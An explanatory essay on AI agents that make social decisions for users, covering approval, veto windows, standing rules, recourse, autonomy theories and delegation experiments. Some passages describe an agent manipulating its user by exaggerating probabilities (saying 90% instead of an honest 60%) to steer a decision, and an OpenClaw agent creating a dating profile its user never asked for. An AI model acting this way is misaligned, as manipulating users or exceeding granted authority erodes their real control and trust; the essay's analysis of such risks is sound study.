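# AI agents that make social decisions for their users: choice, approval and recourse

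## Deciding for a user rather than advising: the basic terms

A social agent is an AI system that acts towards other people in its user's name. It answers messages, accepts or declines invitations, arranges meetings and sometimes negotiates. An ordinary chatbot can help with all of this, but the user decides what to do with its output, whereas a social agent's output goes to other people, who will usually take it as the user's own word. Whether users accept this seems to depend a good deal on which kinds of control they keep, and these are easy to confuse.

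A small example shows how these terms differ. On Tuesday, a friend named Maya texts the user an invitation to dinner at her place on Friday at eight. The user's calendar is empty that evening, but it doesn't show that the user is worn out and half wants a night alone.

### One invitation, five ways to answer it

Suppose the agent only advises. It points out that the user is free on Friday and turned down Maya's last two invitations, and it suggests accepting this one. The user thinks it over and writes the reply. The user has the *final say*, the power to accept or refuse a decision before it takes effect. The agent may still have had a lot of influence, since the reminder about the two refusals makes a third one harder. Influencing a user through the choice of options, framing or timing is *steering*, whether or not the user notices.

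An agent may draft a reply, such as "Friday's perfect, see you at eight", and send it only when the user taps send. That tap is *approval*, which is consent to one particular action, given before the agent takes it. A user who taps send without reading the draft could reject it but doesn't consider whether to.

The agent could instead announce that it will accept at six o'clock unless the user objects. The time until six is a *veto window*, a delay between the agent announcing a decision and the decision taking effect, during which the user can cancel. The user formally keeps the final say, but silence counts as a yes, so someone who spends the afternoon in meetings with their phone off has agreed to dinner without knowing it.

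The user may have set *standing rules*, which are instructions given in advance about what the agent may do, must ask about or must not do. For example, the user may have told the agent weeks ago to accept dinner with close friends on free evenings, ask about invitations from anyone else, and never commit a whole weekend. Maya is a close friend and Friday is free, so the agent accepts her invitation at once. The user did consent, in a sense, but to a class of invitations rather than this one, and weeks earlier, when dinner sounded more appealing.

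Finally, the agent may accept the invitation without a rule to go by and tell the user in the evening. The user then has only *recourse*, which is whatever they can do after a decision has taken effect, such as undoing it, complaining, appealing or claiming compensation. For a dinner, this mostly means writing to Maya to back out, which is more awkward than declining would have been.

Two more controls apply only to tasks with several steps. Suppose Maya would rather go out, and the agent has to message four other guests, agree on a date, book a table and pay a deposit. A *checkpoint* is a chosen point in a longer task at which the agent stops and asks. For example, the agent might handle the messages alone but stop before paying. An *override* is when the user stops or replaces the agent's decision while the agent is carrying it out. Maya might look in halfway, see the agent pressing a guest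 who obviously can't come, and halt it or write the next message personally.

Sorting these by time takes a little care because the agent makes its choice before the reply goes out, and Maya sees only the reply.

| Control | When it works | What it asks of the user | How it can fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | Before the invitation arrives | Foresight | The rule covers Maya but not a tiring week |
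| Approval | Before the reply goes out | Attention to every message | The user taps send unread |
| Veto window | After the agent has chosen, before the reply goes out | Noticing in time | The phone is off |
| Checkpoint | During a longer task, before the next step | A decision at a few chosen points | The agent stops at the deposit, but the mistake was in the guest list |
| Override | While the agent is acting | Watching | The user looks in too late |
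| Recourse | After the reply has gone out | Time, perhaps an apology | Maya has already bought the food |

*Perceived control* is the extent to which people feel that they determine what happens. It can be higher than their actual control, as when a veto window reassures users even though nobody checks it, or lower, as when users with a good set of standing rules feel they have no say at all.

### Scales of automation

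Engineers were dividing decisions between people and machines long before chatbots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which covers underwater vehicles and robot arms that a person directs from a distance, set out a ten-level scale from full human control to full computer control. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) restated the scale, and its middle levels closely fit the dinner invitation. At level four, the computer suggests one option. At level five, it carries out that option if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto, and at level seven, it acts and then informs the human. Above level seven, the human is told less and less, and at level ten the computer ignores the human.

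Parasuraman and colleagues also split a job into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, carrying it out) and let each have its own level of automation. A social agent can, for example, read the calendar and draft a reply without supervision but have no authority to send it.

Standing rules fit the ladder badly, since the same agent might act at level seven for Maya and at level five for a colleague. Shneiderman (2020) objects more generally to single-line scales because they build in the assumption that more automation means less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designers to aim high on both. An agent that answers fifty invitations by itself, under detailed rules and with a stop button in easy reach, would be an attempt to do so, though it's not obvious that anyone can write rules detailed enough for their social life. The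 old scale is still in use. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) drew on it in *Choose Your Agent* to set up an advisor, a coach and a delegate for a bargaining experiment.

A more recent scale starts from the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. On this definition autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability: a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before each step. Their five levels, with the controls that go with them, are:

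1. **Operator.** The user does the planning and the agent helps on request. Maya's message waits until the user asks for help with it.
2. **Collaborator.** User and agent share the work, and the user can take over any part at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and comes back with questions. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way of taking over directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. The user can list in advance which actions need a sign-off.
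5. **Observer.** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Consultant-level and approver-level agents both ask the user questions, but at different stages of a decision. A consultant-level agent would ask whether the user feels like company this week, while an approver-level agent has already picked "yes" and asks the user to confirm it. A tired user might well answer the two questions differently.

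Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with the same example, a research report on the economic impact of generative AI. That task involves no one besides the user, and some of the controls look weaker when other people are involved. An off-switch, for instance, can't undo a message the agent has already sent. Feng and colleagues also leave open how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. For a research report, logins and payments are a decent first guess. But if an invitation comes from someone the user has been quietly avoiding, the agent may have no evidence that replying needs approval.

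Other authors have quickly taken up the five levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's in-house agents by risk, adopts them and calls for more rigorous governance at the higher ones. Experimenters tend to use fewer levels. In *Autonomy Matters*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that took its user's place in a work meeting or a family's travel discussion. One version always asked before sending a message, another never asked, and a third asked only when it detected something sensitive. The third version used approval triggered by a rule, although the researchers chose the rule and a language model determined when it applied.

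### What these agents do in 2026

The dinner example is close to an advertised use. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT read and send Apple Messages on a Mac. One of its suggested prompts, listed in MacRumors' *ChatGPT Can Now Read and Send iMessages on Mac* (2026), asks ChatGPT to check the calendar and reply to a named person with a few free times for dinner next week. By default the user approves each message and its recipients. According to iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026), the user can pick "Allow once" or "Always allow sending to this chat", and OpenAI attaches a warning to the permanent option. The permanent option replaces approval with a standing rule. The rule is fairly crude because it depends on who is in the conversation and not on what they are asking, so the same permission covers replies to Maya about dinner and about her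 request for a loan.

Other products give the agent more freedom from the start. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant designed to act autonomously on the user's behalf, can manage calendars, write emails and send WhatsApp messages, Fortune (2026) reported in January. By October there was a market for agents that work inside messaging apps. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти переходять у месенджери та беруть на себе повсякденні завдання* (2026), a Ukrainian round-up based on TechCrunch's reporting, covers services that schedule meetings, book restaurants, send emails and follow up on them. One of them, Instinct, had just raised $1 billion while still in closed beta.

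In dating, most people seem to use AI mainly for advice. *AI chatbots hit the dating scene, becoming the lovelorn's modern-day Cyrano* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes drafting messages and interpreting replies as the most common use, though this is a reporter's judgement and not a count. Some services go further and choose matches for their users. At an event run by the dating app Known, guests received envelopes revealing whom the AI matchmaker had paired them with, according to a photo caption in South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026).

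The clearest case of an agent deciding alone was probably an accident. *Hot bots* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes Jack Luo, a 21-year-old student in California who told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, "and other platforms" (AFP's paraphrase). The agent created a profile for him on a dating site and began screening potential dates. Luo hadn't asked for that, but his instruction was broad enough to cover it, so it is hard to say whether the agent broke a standing rule or followed a careless instruction.

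### Why social decisions are a special case

As Zhu and colleagues point out, much of the earlier research on people working with AI concerns tasks like medical diagnosis, credit scoring and forecasting, where researchers can check answers against a correct one. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Futuring Social Assemblages*, doubt that findings from such tasks transfer easily to social life, which is more subjective and less well defined. If an agent accepts a dinner invitation for its user, even a pleasant evening won't show that accepting was correct, because a night at home might have been better. The parts of a social decision that an agent can clearly get wrong, such as accepting an invitation for an evening that is already taken, are the easy ones.

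Replies also express who the user is. Luo complained that his profile "doesn't really show who I actually am, authentically", a separate problem from containing errors or attracting the wrong people. Carey Gaynes, a dating coach quoted by ABC News, says of people who let chatbots write for them: "You're using a voice that isn't yours." Participants in Wang and colleagues' study had a related worry, that handing social life to an AI would threaten their agency and identity, since people form both through dealing with others. The study interviewed 24 online graduate students in computer science using storyboards of imagined systems, so it is decent evidence of what people fear but weak evidence of what happens to those who use such agents. Some people also value choosing for themselves, whatever the outcome, and feel an urge to resist when someone takes the choice away (psychologists call this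 urge *reactance*).

Maya is the *other party*, a person affected by what the agent does who did not choose the agent. She has none of the controls in the table above. Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, notes that the person who installs the Messages plugin has to approve its access, but the other people in those conversations do not. OpenAI says that the plugin reads messages only when the user makes a request that needs them, and that the content stays on the Mac by default. Those limits restrict the company and the software but don't give the other party a say. The other party can also be someone with no connection to the user. AFP found that one of the most popular profiles on Luo's dating site used photos of June Chong, a model in Malaysia who had no agent and didn't use dating apps.

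A reply also changes the other party's situation. In the bargaining game that Zhu and colleagues ran, each completed trade changed which trades were still possible for everyone, and each offer or refusal revealed something about what the player wanted. Similarly, once the user accepts Maya's dinner invitation, she stops looking for other company and knows that the user was free.

This is largely why social decisions are so hard to undo. A developer can restore an earlier version of a file without hurting anyone. Some messaging apps let a sender withdraw a message for a short while, but if Maya has already read it, the withdrawal gives her one more thing to interpret. Saying "no" after saying "yes" is also worse than saying "no" at the start. Controls that act before the reply is sent therefore matter more for social agents than for software that edits documents.

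### Decisions for a person and decisions about a person

A social agent decides *for* somebody, whereas a bank that uses software to score a loan applicant, or an employer that uses it to rank CVs, is deciding *about* somebody. Feng and colleagues define a user as whoever makes the initial request for the agent's services, which gives a workable test. The bank asks for the credit score, so the bank is the user and the applicant is the subject of the decision.

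A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the bank applied fair criteria and got the facts right, and needs some way to reach the institution that controls the outcome. The dinner guest, by contrast, wants to know why the agent accepted something the guest would have refused. The guest can change the agent's settings or delete it, whereas the applicant has no such control over the bank, but neither step repairs any damage to the guest's relationship with Maya. Findings on how people react to automated lending or hiring therefore apply only partly to social agents.

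An agent can also decide for one person and about another in the same act. If the agent turns Maya down, it has decided for the user, but it has also decided about Maya, who has no settings to change. Luo's agent worked for Luo while judging every person it screened. Matchmaking apps like Known are even harder to classify. Each dater asked for a match, so the software decides both for and about each of them, and it belongs to a company with its own commercial interests.

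## Arguments for keeping the final say and for giving it away

"Users demand control over their agents" can mean that users want control, and will complain, switch the agent off or never install it if they don't get it. It can also mean that users have a right to control, so a company wrongs them by withholding it, whether or not they notice. Surveys and experiments can show whether users want control, but deciding whether they have a right to it requires argument, though facts about how people choose are still relevant.

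People can accept a decision that isn't legitimate and reject one that is. Suppose the agent suggests a restaurant for an evening with Maya, the user approves, and everyone enjoys it. Neither of them knows that the restaurant pays the agent's maker for each booking. The user would approve again, but has good grounds to complain about how the suggestion came about. Now suppose a well-rested user writes a clear rule to accept dinners with close friends. The agent follows it, and by Friday the user is exhausted and furious about having to go, even though the decision seems legitimate. So users' satisfaction or anger doesn't show whether an agent treats them properly.

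What would make a decision legitimate? The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (2013), in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, starts with someone who clicks "Agree" on a software licence without reading it, and then wonders whether the small print signed away half their income to Bill Gates. One natural view is that consent binds people because it expresses their will, so an unread click doesn't count. Scanlon thinks this view fails in ordinary cases. A gym announces that it is closing and will give away anything left in the lockers after 1 April. A member means to collect a pair of shoes and forgets. The member never decided to give up the shoes, yet the gym does nothing wrong in giving them away. What matters, on this account, is that the member *had* a choice under good enough conditions, even without *making* one. (The software user can probably relax, since nobody could reasonably expect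 to find such a term in a licence.)

The gym's notice is close to a veto window, so silence can legitimately count as a yes if the notice arrives in time, the user can easily act on it and the stakes are modest. An agent that gives two hours' notice while the user's calendar shows back-to-back meetings hasn't done enough. Scanlon allows that for very serious commitments, such as marriage or giving away a lot of property, only explicit and conscious consent may protect people well enough. But other people need to rely on commitments, as Maya did when she bought the food, so he also holds that "I didn't really mean to accept that" can't always be a way out, even when it is true.

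### Three reasons to choose for oneself

This account needs an explanation of why having a choice is valuable. Scanlon gives three reasons and doesn't claim that the list is complete.

The *instrumental* reason is that choosing tends to get people what they want. Scanlon's earlier lectures, *The Significance of Choice* (1988), give the example of ordering in a restaurant, which usually gets people a meal they like. How well this works depends on the chooser's condition and on who else could choose. A diner who is drunk or trying to impress the table may order badly, and a friend who knows an unfamiliar cuisine may order better. With Maya's invitation, the user's own answer is the better guide because the user knows about the tiring week and the agent doesn't. But an agent that could see how the user slept and how the last ten Fridays went might predict how Friday evening will go better than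 a user who says yes on Tuesdays and regrets it by the weekend.

The *representational* reason is that some outcomes mean something different when a person has chosen them. Scanlon wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would pick something she liked better. His choice shows his feelings, his memory of what she likes and his willingness to spend time on it. Accepting Maya's invitation is similar. Even if an agent could predict with certainty that the user would accept, and wrote the same sentence the user would have written, Maya would be wrong to conclude that the user had thought about her and wanted to come.

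This value can also be negative. Scanlon would rather not have his own decision settle whether a friend or a stranger gets a job. Similarly, a user with two invitations for the same Friday might be glad to let the agent pick, so that neither friend takes the answer as a ranking. This works only if the agent follows a neutral rule, such as first come, first served, because a choice based on what it has learned about whom the user prefers would reveal the ranking.

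The *symbolic* reason is that taking a choice away from someone implies they aren't competent to make it, if people normally make that choice for themselves. Scanlon's example is a teenager whose mother insists on choosing their clothes. Adults normally answer their own invitations, so having an agent take this over unasked could be humiliating even if its answers are good.

Walker (2022), in *Value of choice*, applies this reason to medicine and adds that the value lies in having the opportunity to choose, whether or not one uses it. A competent patient whom the doctor never asks may well have lost standing, but a patient who hears the options and asks the doctor to choose has not. The opportunity has to be genuine, so a doctor who acts only on choices that seem sensible hasn't offered one, and presumably neither has an agent that repeats "are you sure?" until the user gives in. Walker thinks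 the insult weighs most on people who already struggle to be recognised as competent, such as teenagers and people whose abilities are declining. If a daughter installs an agent to answer her elderly father's messages without asking him, it could demean him even if he would have sent every reply himself.

Better prediction weakens only the instrumental reason, because the other two don't depend on the chooser knowing best. It is a problem for anyone who defends free choice on the grounds that people know their own interests best. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and John Stuart Mill, accepts that AI weakens this defence, since it can track a person's spending patterns and recurring mistakes better than the person does.

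Scanlon also uses the three reasons to work out when the law may restrict people's choices for their own good. A restriction is likely to seem justified when the possible loss is very serious, people choose badly under the circumstances, making the choice expresses little about them, and the tendency to choose badly is common enough that the restriction doesn't make any group look inferior. Accepting an invitation to a dull dinner isn't a serious loss, and the answer expresses a good deal about the person giving it. The case is stronger for an agent that holds back messages to an ex-partner at two in the morning, though those messages are also very personal.

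### Two psychological accounts

The arguments so far concern what people have reason to want. Psychologists offer two main accounts of what happens when people don't get it, and the accounts lead to different predictions.

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory treats autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and connection to others. Their paper *Self-regulation and the problem of human autonomy* (2006) defines autonomy as regulation by the self, and its opposite as regulation that the person doesn't endorse. Autonomy in this sense doesn't require doing things alone. A user who asked for the agent, understands its rules and agrees with them can act autonomously even if the agent answers every message. Someone whose employer imposed the same agent may lack autonomy even if they approve each draft.

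Ryan, Deci and colleagues (2021) argue that autonomy shows in people's physiology, behaviour and performance as well as in their feelings. The theory therefore predicts that users who feel pressured will do worse, with less energy and commitment, as well as report being unhappy. A user who never endorsed going to Maya's might turn up and be poor company. Ryan and colleagues add that people are sensitive to whether others act willingly, and that this affects how grateful and close they feel. If so, Maya should value an acceptance less once she suspects the user didn't choose it.

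Reactance theory, which Jack Brehm published in 1966, is narrower and makes odder predictions. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes a four-part causal chain: people believe they are free to choose something; something threatens that freedom, if only by making the choice harder; they feel reactance, a drive to get the freedom back; and they try to restore it. *Unveiling the effects of consumers' psychological distance on their reactance*, which applies the theory to restaurant visits under Covid restrictions, describes two typical effects. People value the threatened option more, and they often do the opposite of what someone is urging them to do.

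Suppose the agent writes, "I've told Maya you can't make dinner on Friday. You need the rest." A user who had no strong feelings about the dinner may now want to go. Reactance theory gives a reason for the dinner to become more attractive, while self-determination theory mainly gives a reason to expect resentment. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* lists arguing back, disparaging the source and aggression as other signs of reactance. It also cites a meta-analysis of 20 studies to support the view that reactance combines anger with hostile thoughts.

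*Exploring college students' resistance to mandatory use of sports apps* draws on earlier findings that greater perceived threats produce stronger reactance. The inferred motive also seems to matter. *Beyond Standard Defaults* explains that shoppers resist a preselected green product more when they attribute the preselection to profit-seeking than when they attribute it to real concern for the environment. An agent that says Maya's restaurant is fully booked should provoke less reactance than one that seems to be pushing a partner restaurant, although both rule out the user's preferred place.

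Both accounts come mostly from settings in which one person or institution puts pressure on another, such as lockdowns, compulsory apps and persuasive advertising. A social agent is the user's own tool. That might reduce reactance, since the user can switch it off, or increase it, since people may see interference from their own assistant as a kind of betrayal, and neither theory settles which. People also feel reactance only when they perceive a threat, so it can't protect them from steering they don't notice.

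### When the final say is empty

A user can keep the final say and still have little influence over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks her favourite. If she learns nothing and the subordinate has a proposal, she approves it, because choosing blindly would probably be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior could still refuse.

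Let $E$ be the chance that the superior informs herself and $e$ the chance that the subordinate does. $B$ is the value to her of her best project, and $\alpha$ is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, she can expect

$$E B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B.$$

The second term covers the cases in which the user approves a draft without looking into it properly. Suppose the user looks properly into one message in ten and the agent always has a draft ready ($E = 0.1$, $e = 1$). The agent then has real authority over nine replies in ten. If its aims are close to the user's, with $\alpha = 0.8$, the user gets 82% of the best possible result. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the user gets 37%. The user has the same right to refuse in both cases, and nearly all the difference comes from how well the agent's aims match the user's.

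Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common for people with busy inboxes. Their other main result applies less well to software agents. In a firm, a boss who often intervenes discourages subordinates from investigating, because she may overrule whatever they find. Software has no motivation to lose, so a user gives up less by intervening than a manager would. A superior can also partly make up for her own lack of information. If some options would be clearly bad for her, she can withhold approval until the subordinate provides checkable information that rules them out. Similarly, a user might let an agent accept an invitation only after it shows her the original message and her calendar for the following morning.

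AI suggestions can influence what people write and the opinions they express even when they keep final approval, according to earlier findings noted in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026). *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the economists' distinction to AI systems that advise organisations. It argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep final approval.

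In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) ask when an algorithm can control a person's decision through its recommendation alone. In their model, the person sees some features of a case, hears a recommendation between 0 and 1, and makes a decision on the same scale. The person's habits determine which decision follows each recommendation. The algorithm has a target decision, and it has full control in a given case if and only if some recommendation, true or false, would lead the person to that target.

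Their numerical example comes from lending. A loan manager underweights high probabilities, so that hearing a probability $n$ leads to a decision at

$$g(n) = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{n} + \sqrt{1-n}}.$$

The manager in effect takes the square root of the odds the algorithm shows. If the true chance of repayment is 0.8, the odds are 4 to 1. If the algorithm shows those odds, the manager treats them as 2 to 1 and decides as if the chance were 0.67. For the manager to decide as if the chance were 0.8, the algorithm must show odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

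Here the exaggeration corrects a mistake, but it can equally well exploit one. Suppose the dinner guest has the same habit and accepts invitations only when the evening seems at least 75% likely to be enjoyable. If the agent gives its honest estimate for Friday, 60%, the guest treats it as 55% and declines. If the agent's maker wants a yes, the agent has to say 90%, which the guest treats as exactly 75%. The guest then accepts, and has had the final say throughout, but the real 60% chance falls short of the guest's own standard.

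The algorithm would need to know the person's habits, but it can learn them without ever lying. In Xu and Dean's main example, the past cases only need to vary enough and include two that looked the same to the person but received different honest recommendations. An agent with a year of invitations on file would probably have many such pairs.

If someone has decided to stay at home whatever the agent says, no recommendation will change that. A firm standing rule may therefore protect a user better than case-by-case approval. The agent also loses control when people recognize its exaggeration. A guest who works out that "90%" means 60% can correct for it. Xu and Dean show that when both sides adjust to each other and their aims conflict, the algorithm eventually gives only rough information, such as a broad interval containing the true value. The further apart the aims, the rougher the advice,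 until the algorithm makes the same recommendation in every case and the person ignores it. Wary users therefore also lose useful detail.

These results describe a limiting case, because Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the true values without error and that the person has no private information. A tired user does have private information, so a social agent would probably have less than perfect control. Xu and Dean leave open how a person would detect manipulation. They also describe a problem they call "accountability laundering", in which the person remains answerable for decisions that the algorithm's designer in effect makes.

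### The case for handing decisions over

If users often approve decisions without looking, it might be better for designers to ask for far fewer approvals instead of making users look harder at each one.

Delegating is itself a choice. A person who hires an accountant or lets a friend order dinner hasn't given up self-government, and forcing them to decide everything alone would override what they want. The accounts above mostly support this. In self-determination theory, what matters is whether people endorse what happens, and they can endorse an arrangement in which someone else acts. On the symbolic account, willing delegation demeans nobody. Walker describes a patient who hears the options, says he doesn't know what to do and asks his adult daughter to decide. As far as standing is concerned, the doctors may act on her answer. By the same reasoning, a company that makes users approve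 every text because it thinks they ought to decide is slightly condescending.

Aghion and Tirole treat a superior's time as a scarce resource that each retained decision uses up, so an extra approval request can reduce a user's real authority over all the others, even without approval fatigue. A user who hands over forty routine replies and thinks properly about three may have more control than one who skims all forty-three. Aghion and Tirole's model also supports keeping decisions that matter a lot to the user, that the user already knows a great deal about, or on which the agent's aims may differ. Answers to old friends would usually qualify, because they matter to the user and the user knows the friends well.

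An agent could make this judgement message by message. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using the OpenClaw agent, cites Eric Horvitz's principle that automated agents should weigh the expected loss from acting against that from deferring to the user. Suppose the agent is 95% sure of a reply and asking takes half a minute of the user's time. If a wrong reply takes two minutes to put right, the expected loss from acting is six seconds, and the agent should go ahead. If it takes half an hour of apologies, the expected loss is a minute and a half, and the agent should ask. This method is weak for social decisions because nobody has a good estimate, in minutes, of the harm a slight to Maya would do.

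The strongest argument for delegation is that an agent might serve people better than the choices they make in practice. Even on Scanlon's account, choosing has less instrumental value when people choose in poor conditions, and they answer many messages while tired, rushed or keen to please. A loyal agent could instead follow aims they set when they were calm. An agent might also do better than a human proxy. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), a study of AI agents in planning for future medical care, cites evidence that human proxies often reinterpret or override a patient's wishes under stress or conflict. An agent with no feelings about the outcome might at least avoid that failure. Some users would therefore be right to give up the final say over much of their social life, and a plausible theory of autonomy would allow it.

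### Four replies

Much of this depends on what "loyal" means and on whether the decision to delegate was a good one. Walker concedes that the patient who hands the choice to his daughter may not have understood the risks and benefits, so the delegation might not be autonomous even if it is respectful. Jack Luo also delegated, but he did not have a dating profile in mind when he did so.

One worry is that an agent's choices could gradually change its user's habits. AIhub's *AI and human autonomy* (2020) summarises an analysis by Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman of software whose rewards depend on what users do, such as a video recommender that aims for clicks. The user's reactions train the software, its selections shape the next reactions, and the loop can carry people away from what benefits them. A social agent could create a similar loop even if nobody intended it. It might decline a few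 dinners for a tired user, treat the lack of complaint as approval, and decline more. Friends would then invite the user less often, and within a year the user's record would look like that of someone who likes to stay in. Even a perfect prediction of what a shy person would do this Friday may be the wrong guide if that person wants to become more sociable.

Loss of skill is a second worry. *Unmitigated?* (2026), which examines how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes mental enfeeblement in its definition of lost human agency and quotes a warning from IBM that agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently. Neither the definition nor the warning measures the risk. Loss of skill is plausible in social life because turning someone down kindly takes practice. It would also undermine the final say, because a user who hasn't written a difficult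 message in two years may be a poor judge of the agent's draft. But people who use templates, greeting cards and advice from friends seem to keep the skill, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Divided loyalty is harder to dismiss. The company that builds the agent has aims of its own. Park uses the term "stacked delegation" for cases where an organisation hands judgement to an AI system whose vendor has already set limits that the organisation can't change. He tested this on business decisions, not social ones. He compared versions of an open-weight model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor tunes a model towards values such as honesty and harm avoidance. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation under legitimate pressure from the context. In his formal model, a system must depart about three times as far from its normal behaviour to reverse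 a recommendation it favours 99% of the time as to reverse one it favours 90% of the time.

Some of these limits are good for everyone. An agent that refuses to tell Maya that the user is ill, when the user just wants a quiet night, protects her from a lie that would have helped the user. A hidden preference for partner restaurants benefits only the company. In both cases the agent isn't fully loyal to the user, who may not be able to tell why it behaves as it does. In the economists' model, the user doesn't set $\alpha$ and can't easily observe it.

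These three worries all concern agents that are flawed or used carelessly, and better design might answer much of them. The remaining reply, that some things are worth doing oneself, applies even to an ideal agent. The Cosmos Institute essay finds this idea in Mill, who held that choosing exercises human faculties and makes someone a person. Survey participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) seem to agree in part, since their judgements about delegation reflected the value they attached to taking part, as well as trust and money. Friendship may be the clearest example. Answering Maya is a small part of being her friend, so a user who delegates all such answers gives up part of the friendship, even if the dinners still happen. The argument is weaker for logistics, since confirming a table for six doesn't develop anyone's character, and delegating such tasks might leave a person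 more time to spend with friends.

### Predictions that experiments can test

Unlike arguments about what users have a right to, accounts of what people want make predictions. They all predict that people will sometimes refuse a helpful agent, so a refusal alone does little to show which account is right. It helps to compare what each account predicts when the alternatives are held constant.

| Account | What to expect if it is right | What would count against it |
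|---|---|---|
| Instrumental value | People delegate once they see that the agent gets better results | They give up money to keep a choice that the agent makes equally well |
| Representational value | Resistance lasts despite good results, and is stronger for a reply to a friend than for a table booking | People delegate both equally readily |
| Symbolic value | A genuine chance to decide raises acceptance even among people who never use it | An unused option makes no difference |
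| Self-determination | The same agent gets a better reception, and users engage more, when they chose it and endorse its rules | Imposed and chosen agents do equally well |
| Reactance | A blocked option becomes more attractive, and people go against the agent even at a cost, but only if they notice the pressure | People are annoyed but don't value the blocked option more |
| Formal and real authority | As requests pile up, users approve more bad proposals while keeping the same right to refuse | Users catch as many bad proposals among fifty as among five |
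| Control by recommendation | Tailored exaggeration moves unsuspecting users, firm limits stop it, and warned users discount honest advice too | Warned users discount only the false advice |

Testing several of these arguments requires real stakes. People can easily say on a questionnaire that they'd never let software answer a friend, but paying to keep the decision shows how much it is worth to them. An experimenter who wants to isolate the value of control has to make the agent exactly as good as the participant, or adjust for the difference, because a refusal to delegate may otherwise only reflect doubts about the agent's competence. To separate reactance from ordinary disappointment, the experimenter also has to measure how much participants want the blocked option before and after the agent interferes. To test steering, the experimenter must keep some participants unaware of it, so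 their satisfaction afterwards can't serve as evidence that the agent left them free to choose.

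## Experiments on whether people will hand over a decision

Researchers can measure how much people value the final say by offering them two decision-makers and varying whether each one grants it and what else each one offers. Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) did this for investing and dating in *Beyond algorithm aversion*. They used nearly the same method for both, so their results allow a comparison between financial and social decisions.

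Every participant read about a human expert and an algorithm, then rated which they would choose from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). The expert and the algorithm each either gave the participant the final say or didn't, and each offered either a high or a low benefit. Each participant saw one of the sixteen possible combinations. In the investment scenario, a decision-maker that gave the participant the final say would make a recommendation, and no money would leave the participant's account without permission. For one that didn't, the description said "You cannot influence the decision", and the money would leave the account automatically. The experiments therefore compare approval with no control, and leave out intermediate arrangements such as veto windows and standing rules.

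There were three experiments, and the researchers registered their plans for all of them in advance. In *imagined investing*, 211 British adults pictured themselves investing a tenth of their monthly income, at an estimated return of 3% or 21%. In *paid investing*, 210 people received £1 to invest, and those who picked a decision-maker with a final say got a "BUY!" and an "ABORT!" button. In *imagined dating*, 210 people aged 18 to 50 pictured a dating service where a human or an algorithm picked their match with 75% or 95% accuracy. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but these samples add up to 631.)

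### How much the final say counted

Schaap and colleagues report the weight of each feature as η² (eta squared), the share of all the variation in the ratings that the feature accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{feature}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

$SS$ stands for "sum of squares". The total adds up the squared differences due to each feature, each combination of features, and the remaining variation between individuals. In imagined investing, the total is about 1,133. The algorithm's return accounts for 289.5 of that, so its η² is .255, or about a quarter of the variation. Whether the algorithm left the participant the final say accounts for 15.4, an η² of .014.

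| Feature | Imagined investing | Paid investing | Imagined dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's return or accuracy | .255 | .248 | .101 |
| Expert's return or accuracy | .201 | .214 | .075 |
| Final say over the algorithm | .014 | .005 (not significant) | .148 |
| Final say over the expert | .020 | below .001 (not significant) | .133 |

Having the final say mattered a little in imagined investing, had no detectable effect in paid investing, and mattered more than accuracy did in dating.

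Because η² is based on squares, it exaggerates large effects, so the average ratings are a useful check. In imagined investing, increasing the algorithm's return from 3% to 21% raised the average rating from 2.57 to 4.97, while adding a final say raised it from 3.49 to 3.99. The effect of the return was about five times as large in average ratings, but eighteen times as large in η². In dating, adding a final say over the algorithm raised the average from 2.66 to 4.36, and higher accuracy raised it from 2.89 to 4.19.

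These averages also give a rough idea of how people trade a better result against having the final say. Suppose the algorithm offers the better result without a final say, and the expert offers the worse result with one. If the separate effects simply add up, swapping the two offers moves the average investor 3.4 points towards whoever now offers the higher return, and the average dater 0.9 points towards whoever now offers the final say. These figures are approximate because there were a few small interactions between the effects. The daters put the final say first, but not by much, since 20 extra points of accuracy made up for roughly three-quarters of the effect of losing it.

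The daters wanted the final say over a human matchmaker almost as much as over an algorithm, so distrust of machines can't explain that preference. They leaned slightly towards the human, with an average rating of 3.5 on a scale where 4 is neutral, and more so when both decision-makers offered the same degree of control, with an average of about 3.1. Neither group of investors leaned significantly either way.

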